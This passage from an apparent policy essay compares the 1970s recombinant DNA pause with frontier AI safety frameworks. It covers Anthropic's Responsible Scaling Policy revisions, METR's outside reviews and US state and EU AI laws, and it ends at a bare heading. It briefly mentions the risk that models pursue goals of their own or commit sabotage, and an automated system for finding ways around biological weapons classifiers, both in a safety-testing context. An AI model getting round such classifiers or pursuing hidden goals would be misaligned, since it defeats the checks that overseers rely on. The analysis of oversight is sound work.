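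Finally, researchers gave up little by obeying. The pause covered only a few types of experiment, and they could work on something else in the meantime. Since their rivals had stopped too, nobody expected to fall behind. Even so, the agreement was under strain by the time of the meeting, where James Watson, who had signed the letter, argued for ending the pause. The agreement might not have survived a pause of several years.

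Later events suggest that the low stakes mattered. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and several groups began racing to copy the gene for insulin. In 1977 it emerged that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had used a piece of carrier DNA in this work before the NIH had certified it. They said they had misunderstood its status, and repeated the work with an approved one. The rules already carried a penalty when the breach happened, which is hard to explain if compliance depends on formal enforcement alone. The breach makes more sense if the gain from moving quickly had risen.

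### Asilomar's name and the 2023 pause letter

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, invited AI researchers and others to the same conference centre. They produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants who voted on it. One principle is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards.

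The participants met where the biologists had met, but they reached a different kind of agreement. In 1975 the biologists had matched types of experiment with types of laboratory, so a researcher could work out what to do on returning home. The AI principles did not specify which safety standards a team should meet or ask anyone to stop doing anything, and no funder made following them a condition of funding. It is therefore hard to say whether AI developers have broken the principles, or to count them as a norm that failed.

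In March 2023 the institute made a more specific request. Its open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

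The leading companies did not agree to a pause. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. Elon Musk, one of the letter's best-known signatories, launched an AI company, xAI, in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter.

The differences from 1974 help to show what can replace formal enforcement, though the comparison is not entirely fair, since the 2023 letter covered the companies' main line of work and the biologists had given up only a few experiments. Berg and several others who called for the 1974 pause gave up experiments of their own. Most of those who signed in 2023 had no large training run to stop, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. The companies depended on different investors and customers, so no single funder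 could threaten them all. A company could also train a model in private for months and profit from it without publishing its methods.

The wording was also a problem. Experts had no agreed way to tell in advance whether a system would be "more powerful than GPT-4", whereas biologists could tell whether an experiment involved a gene for a toxin. Even a company that wanted to comply would have had to trust its competitors to interpret the phrase in the same way. An agreement between competitors to stop might also have raised questions under competition law.

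Low commercial stakes may have helped the biologists, but they are not always necessary. Nuclear plants are worth billions of dollars, yet their owners accept intrusive inspections from rivals. A small community is not enough on its own, since only a handful of companies could train a model like GPT-4 in 2023. Unlike those companies, the nuclear operators shared the cost of one another's accidents and had a regulator that could close any plant. There are too few cases to tell which of these features mattered most, or whether they work only in combination.

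### Do fields choose codes that will not bind them?

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because fields often choose their own form of enforcement. An industry that intends to keep its promises has less to fear from inspectors than one that doesn't. Suppose ten fields each have a written code. In five of them, 80% of people would follow it without any penalty, and in the other five only 40% would. If the first five accept inspectors and the others refuse, a researcher will find that compliance is twice as high where there are inspectors, even if the inspectors have no effect.

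There are good reasons to expect this kind of selection. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they had appeared only in industries that citizens and governments saw as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Such industries want to look better quickly, and some hope to avoid regulation. King and Lenox point out that a fishing community that overfishes runs out of fish, whereas the chemical industry was protecting its reputation. A trade association can defend a reputation by changing what people believe, without changing what its members do.

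If that is right, a code may lack sanctions because the people who adopted it didn't want to be bound by it, and the lack of sanctions may also lead people to disobey it. Someone who copied medical ethics into AI may have left out the licensing boards because they would have been inconvenient. Adding a penalty could still help in that case, and might even be more necessary, but the field would probably resist or try to weaken it.

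Selection can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction, making enforcement look less effective than it is. Governments tend to impose enforcement after something has gone badly wrong, as the United States did with medical research after Tuskegee, so strictly regulated fields may have started out with worse problems. Nobody knows which of the two biases is larger.

The best evidence comes from cases in which outsiders imposed enforcement on a known date, whether or not the people affected wanted it. Two such cases are the 1966 grant rule and the journals' registration requirement, and compliance rose sharply after each. This supports a fairly strong causal claim about a narrow set of duties. Enforcement makes many more people comply, at least on paper, when a duty is specific and easy to check and breaking it means losing something they cannot easily get elsewhere.

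The evidence that enforcement also reduces harm is weaker. Nobody has measured how many injuries review boards prevent, and certifying chemical companies had no detectable effect on their emissions or accidents. The broadest claim, that borrowed principles lose their force *because* they were adopted without their enforcement, is plausible but unproven. AI ethics lacked medicine's penalties, but it also had vaguer duties, stronger competition and less agreement about its aims, and no one has found a case where only the penalties differed. A norm can also hold for a time without a law behind it, as the biologists' did for several months, although they had colleagues who would have noticed a breach and a funder they could not risk offending.

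The American nuclear industry may soon provide another test. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to reduce inspections, and that its chair has justified this partly by citing the industry's robust safety culture. That culture may weaken as inspectors come less often if it depends on the regulator. If established plants do just as well with less supervision, peer pressure is more powerful than King and Lenox believed.

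The companies developing new types of reactor will be harder to learn from, because they can choose whether to join INPO. In April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors was taking part in INPO's scheme for suppliers. The American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that TerraPower became a member that July. If the companies that join are safer than those that don't, INPO's inspections may be the reason, or careful companies may have been more willing to accept inspection.

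## Have frontier AI companies kept the safety promises they wrote for themselves?

Unlike the companies developing new reactors, frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no existing inspectorate they can choose to join. Since 2023 many of them have written their own rules for handling dangerous models, and several have signed broader promises to governments. Many of these promises are more specific than the principles that AI ethics took from medicine, so outsiders can check some of them.

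### What a frontier safety framework contains

A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it will test for and respond to dangerous capabilities in its models. Anthropic published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) starts from capability thresholds, which are abilities that would call for stronger protection if a model had them. A model crosses one threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic tests how close its models are to this threshold. For models above it, the company promises safeguards that include classifiers, programs that scan conversations and block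 dangerous content, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed the risk adequately and may go ahead.

Another threshold concerns AI research itself, because AI that speeds up its own development could bring all the other dangers closer. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold increase overall. A year at double the rate would bring two years' progress, or an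 81-fold increase.

Anthropic's policy assigns the six jobs of enforcement as follows:

| Job | Who does it under Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| Turning principles into specific duties | The company's executives propose the rules and its board approves them |
| Finding breaches | Employees can report them, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures |
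| Judging them independently | Nobody outside the company; the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy |
| Penalising them | The company takes whatever corrective action it considers proportionate |
| Compensating the injured | Nobody |
| Controlling who may change the rule | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose members have no financial stake in the company |

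Anthropic therefore writes its own rule, judges whether it has followed it, and can change it. It has some internal checks. At least 200 employees see its regular risk reports unredacted, and they could object, as Google's employees did over the Pentagon contract. If the company justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve. But none of these people could fine Anthropic or take away a licence.

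### How companies scored on their promises to governments

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined by the following summer. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, report what the models could and could not do, and protect unreleased weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

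A company that scored zero here may still have protected its weights well and said nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. The average also includes companies such as Adobe that were not building frontier models. The scores are better evidence that the public could not check many of the promises than that companies broke them. That still matters in Becker's model, because a company faces no penalty and loses no reputation for a breach that nobody can see.

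The next set of promises was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Twenty companies eventually signed. In November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of them still had not published a framework. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, counted twelve companies with frameworks in early 2026, which suggests that the other eight still had none. Publishing a document is one of the easiest commitments a company could make, yet two fifths of the signatories missed the deadline and faced no formal penalty.

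The twelve frameworks scored poorly when SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues reported scores between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks did not specify a numerical limit on the risk the company would tolerate, or the level of capability at which it would stop development.

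SaferAI campaigns for stricter risk management, so its criteria are probably demanding, and they measure what companies promised rather than what they did. A company that promises very little will get a poor rating for its framework but can easily score well on keeping its promises. Anthropic's policy history shows this tension most clearly, because Anthropic promised more than most and published its reasons when it changed its commitments.

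### Anthropic's original promise

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to putting a stricter set of safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of capability. The company called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 to models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic described the next two levels only loosely because it did not yet know what safeguards such models would need. If it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

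A promise to act when a specific event happens has two advantages over a general principle. A company can accept it before having to give anything up, and its staff can later point to the event that should trigger action. But somebody must decide whether the event has happened.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, so they might have underestimated what it could do. Another set was not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. The company judged that all these shortfalls posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

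Three days' delay hardly matters, and few companies would have admitted to it. Anthropic lengthened the intervals to produce better tests, and that may have worked. But a restaurant that fails a hygiene rule cannot relax the rule. Anthropic also narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. A footnote to the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic amended it to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Defending against such people is extremely hard, so the narrower standard may have been more realistic, but nobody outside the company had to agree that it was safe enough.

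Anthropic (2026) says its policy led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their frameworks, and informed laws that now require such documents. These claims are plausible, but the company is judging its own success and might have built the classifiers anyway to avoid a scandal.

Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company deserves credit for publishing this, but an outside inspector might have found the gap sooner.

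### What version 3.0 removed and added

One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

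Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the entry-level threshold and the duty to produce an affirmative case. To meet the new threshold for AI research, AI would have to compress two years of progress into one, which was roughly the old policy's higher threshold.

The biggest change was to the promise to pause. Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped this language and divided the old commitments into those Anthropic would keep whatever its rivals did, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, and recommendations for the whole industry. Security strong enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights became one of the recommendations.

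In return, Anthropic promised to publish two kinds of document. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from the company's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it decided to go ahead. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for improving safety, which are "not hard commitments" but against which the company publicly grades its progress. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for instance, records that Anthropic built, almost three months ahead of schedule, an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers. To decide whether the system was good enough, the company compared its results with those of outsiders who had competed for rewards for finding such weaknesses.

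Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite, the first being that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the models would help somebody make a weapon in a real laboratory. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

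It also said governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.

Finally, some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND had described the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. A company that paused until it reached that level might wait for years while less careful companies moved ahead. In Anthropic's view, this could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

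### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe its promise to pause was binding, then withdrew it before keeping it became a burden. Williams and Freund, speaking for themselves and not for GovAI, agree that the company gave this impression and failed to correct it. But they point out that the policy had always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The much broader 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. This version was in a footnote that most people who praised the policy had probably not read.

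Williams and Freund at first took a rather negative view of version 3.0, mainly because it dropped the promise. Breaking that promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Admitting in a Risk Report that the risk is too high, then deploying the model anyway, would attract less attention. Under the model of self-interested compliance, the rewrite made going ahead less damaging to the company's reputation. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

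They became more positive after comparing Anthropic's options. It could keep the promise and pause, which they already thought unlikely. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about the risks. They prefer the last option because they think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it will not follow. They think the Roadmap and the Risk Reports partly make up for the change, though Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

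They also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. Crossing a threshold could force Anthropic to pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it had crossed one. This is a good argument against letting a company judge for itself whether it has triggered a heavy penalty, but it does not show that the penalty was the part to remove. Missouri's licensing board did not need Duncan and Gillum to confess. If an independent body had decided when a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic's reluctance would have mattered much less.

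Strictly speaking, Anthropic did not break its promise to pause, because it changed the promise before it had to pause. Google had done much the same with its pledge on weapons. Anthropic's change is harder to reconcile with its Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, because version 3.0 no longer contains an unconditional promise of that kind. However, the Seoul text let each company set its own thresholds, so Anthropic could argue that it had only set them differently.

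Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought best. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which made the system slightly more independent. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December 2026.

### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

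OpenAI, like Anthropic, gave itself an escape clause. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could lower its requirements if another developer produced a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and conclude that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

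Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 stated that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones, but it did not list specific conditions as OpenAI's did. Anthropic, by contrast, now starts with a lower level of safeguards and promises to go further in certain situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It has also promised to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

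These clauses address a real problem, that careful companies can lose business to less careful rivals, but they can also let one company's lapse spread to others. Suppose three companies each require six months of safety work before releasing a certain kind of model, and each may relax its rule if a rival does less. One of them releases a model after two months. The other two then cut their safety work to three months each, which is still more than the first company did. The three companies' total safety work has fallen by more than half, even though two of them have complied with their policies.

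The companies must also judge their rivals with little information. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether one of its scenarios applies, and will have to use its best judgment. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 could see roughly what other laboratories were doing, and each expected the others to stop. An AI company that suspects its rivals of skipping safety precautions has a reason to do the same, and may never find out whether its suspicion was correct.

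### An outside reviewer without power

Outside reviewers could supply some of the missing information, and Anthropic has given one of them unusual access. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

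Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. In the public version, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was the threshold (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic also said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. In the private version, which METR could read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

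METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it made the company seem further from the threshold than its private analysis did.

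METR published a broader investigation the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

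METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3, and in one of its main calculations the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. If careful investigators cannot be more precise than this, a rule that depends on whether the figure has reached two is hard to apply. Anthropic's complaint that thresholds are ambiguous was therefore fair, but the ambiguity also gives a great deal of freedom to the company that judges whether a threshold has been reached.

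The public cannot check much of METR's reasoning in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could make the race faster. But a company protecting its commercial lead would give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR was at least able to disclose that the redactions existed and which of its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

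The terms for outside reviewers had been more restrictive before. METR (2026) notes that when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release, Anthropic could review and edit its summary. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it neither did so nor redacted anything. METR relied on the company's goodwill to continue its work, because Anthropic could decide not to invite it back. The nuclear operators' inspectors also keep most of their findings private, but they can turn to a regulator that can close the plant.

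### The threshold in the prospectus

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In an amended prospectus, it warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic filed a second amendment saying it had determined that the threshold was met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. On 9 November, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true because the policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration.

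METR's findings may have prompted the announcement, but Anthropic's lawyers also had reason to be cautious, because investors who lose money can sue over a misleading prospectus. New internal results could also have changed the company's mind. Or the rewrite may have worked as Williams and Freund hoped, making Anthropic more candid about the danger because it could now admit to crossing the threshold without having to pause.

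Outsiders had already reached a similar conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company seemed to have crossed the threshold. But under the policy, only a determination by Anthropic had any effect.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and examine its models' behaviour systematically. It must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model above the threshold. The industry-wide recommendation, which Anthropic does not promise to meet unilaterally, is much stricter. It says a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its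 models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one.

The old promise might have faced its first serious test here, less than nine months after Anthropic withdrew it. No one can know whether the company would have paused. It had never fully defined the safeguards for that level, and it could have pointed to its rivals and used the escape clause. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any frontier company whose model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expects a company to act if its model is obviously dangerous but has not technically crossed the threshold. On this view, the written rule has little force of its own, and the decision depends on the judgment of the people in charge.

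### Costly steps that no rule required

Leaders of AI companies do sometimes choose caution even when it slows them down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its work on *alignment*, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and called it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI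 models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models too.

If Anthropic lost as much from the delay as Amodei says, then it did hold back because of a norm of caution. This is the best evidence that a frontier company can restrain itself without the threat of a penalty. But no published commitment specified the six weeks, so it isn't evidence that the written policy restrained the company. Outsiders also have only the company's word for when training would otherwise have started. It is harder to judge how much a company gives up by pausing releases, because it loses sales but can still use its best model to speed up its own research.

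Amodei credits a different mechanism, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Job candidates would then be imposing a reputational penalty, which could be strong while skilled researchers are scarce. But this works only for practices that candidates can see and care about, and Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that his company's example improves the others.

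He does not think it is enough. In the same essay he asks for legislation on risk assessment, audits and the pace of development. Anthropic's policy likewise states that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

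## What have governments put behind the companies' promises?

When Amodei called for legislation in November 2026, three American states and the European Union already had laws on frontier AI. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The state laws let companies write most of their own safety rules, but allow the state's attorney general to sue companies that break them.

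### A company must follow the framework it wrote

SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York uses the same thresholds, which in practice cover a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

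California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security of unreleased weights, and risks from models the company uses only internally. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides what it will do when a model crosses one.

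The requirement to "comply with" a framework turns a company's promises into legal duties. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. Before 2026, the company could skip the test and risk little more than its reputation. Now the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation, even if the model is harmless. By contrast, Ernst & Whinney's guidelines mattered in court only because a client had lost money.

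The company can still change its promise. If the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. A company that no longer wants outside tests can delete the requirement, explain that its own tests have improved, and lawfully skip the next outside test.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as creating "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". This seems too generous, because a court in a negligence case asks whether the defendant was careful enough, whereas under SB 53 it would mostly ask whether the company followed its own written framework. The law does impose one important duty on developers regardless of what their frameworks contain. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statement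 was reasonable and in good faith.

### Why legislators let companies write the rules

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach as a way out of a dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they leave the public exposed. SB 53 leaves it to companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Governments can then check what companies tell them and write better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

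In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law relies heavily on trust, with little verification. The group points out that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also objects that the law sets no minimum for what a company must promise.

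A legislature that had written detailed testing rules in 2023 would probably have chosen the quick biology tests that soon became inadequate for Anthropic's models. That is a reason to let someone update the rules quickly, but it need not be the company. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that more should follow SB 53, and that California needs to strengthen its ability to assess models.

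The small number of experts makes independent checking harder. One of the Carnegie report's authors has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author now works for the California office that receives incident reports. These moves show that companies and their overseers recruit from the same small group, though they do not show that the report is biased.

### How the four laws compare

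| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
| What they must publish | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data |
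| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in this law | Yes | Through the EU's general whistleblower law |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the Commission can evaluate models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
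| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 | Duties in August 2025; fines in August 2026 |

All three states also require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have created a national standard in practice, because companies offer the same models throughout the country.

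New York's law was originally quite different from California's. Phillips-Robins and Singer found that amendments had left only minor but meaningful differences (*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, 2026). One is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets the office write regulations, including additional reporting requirements, and requires the companies to pay its costs.

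New York will also prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement, and Illinois has a similar rule. The New York statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the law does not authorise the office to reject a statement because a model is dangerous, so the requirement only slightly resembles licensing. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, a very small sum for a large developer.

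California's whistleblower rules are more substantial. A company may not punish employees who work on the risk of critical incidents for telling the authorities about a serious danger or a breach of the law. It must also give them an anonymous way to report internally, with monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Late amendments removed contractors from this protection, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Some of the people best placed to notice a skipped safety test may therefore be unprotected.

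### What the Illinois auditors will check

Illinois does more than the other states to find breaches. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. METR had similar access at Anthropic in 2026, but only because the company agreed to it.

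Under Illinois SB 315, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which mainly means publishing the required documents and following its own framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from transparency to verification, but the auditor does not have to decide whether the framework would keep anyone safe. The chemical industry's auditors had a similarly narrow task, and researchers found that they had no significant effect on emissions or accidents.

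Illinois's scheme has two advantages over the chemical industry's. The attorney general can penalise a company for a breach that an auditor finds, and the public will get a redacted copy of each report. But each developer chooses its own auditor and can switch the following year. An auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient, as did the commercial review boards in the GAO's undercover test.

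### How much would a penalty hurt?

For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, and New York's $3 million penalty for a later violation is 0.6%. Frontier companies are much larger. For one with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005%, or about 26 minutes of sales.

California and New York both reduced their penalties before the laws were final. California's legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York cut both of its maximums by nine tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation could originally have cost a company $10 million, and each later one $30 million. Even New York's original maximum for a first violation would have been only 0.05% of the company's $20 billion in revenue.

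The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so a smaller provider could be fined more than 3% of its turnover. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, or 600 times California's penalty for one violation.

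In Becker's model, deterrence depends on the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the $20 billion company expected a 10% chance of a $1 million penalty for skipping a safety test, its expected loss would be $100,000. It earns about $55 million a day, so if the test delayed a profitable model by even one day, skipping it could be much cheaper. If the penalty were $600 million, the same 10% chance would make the expected loss $60 million, which is more than the company earns in a day.

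These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference between the American and European laws. An attorney general can allege several violations at once, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could cause it to lose customers and staff. The EU's 3% is also a maximum, and the Commission may never impose a fine close to it. But the state penalties alone are unlikely to deter a large company.

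### The attack on Hugging Face

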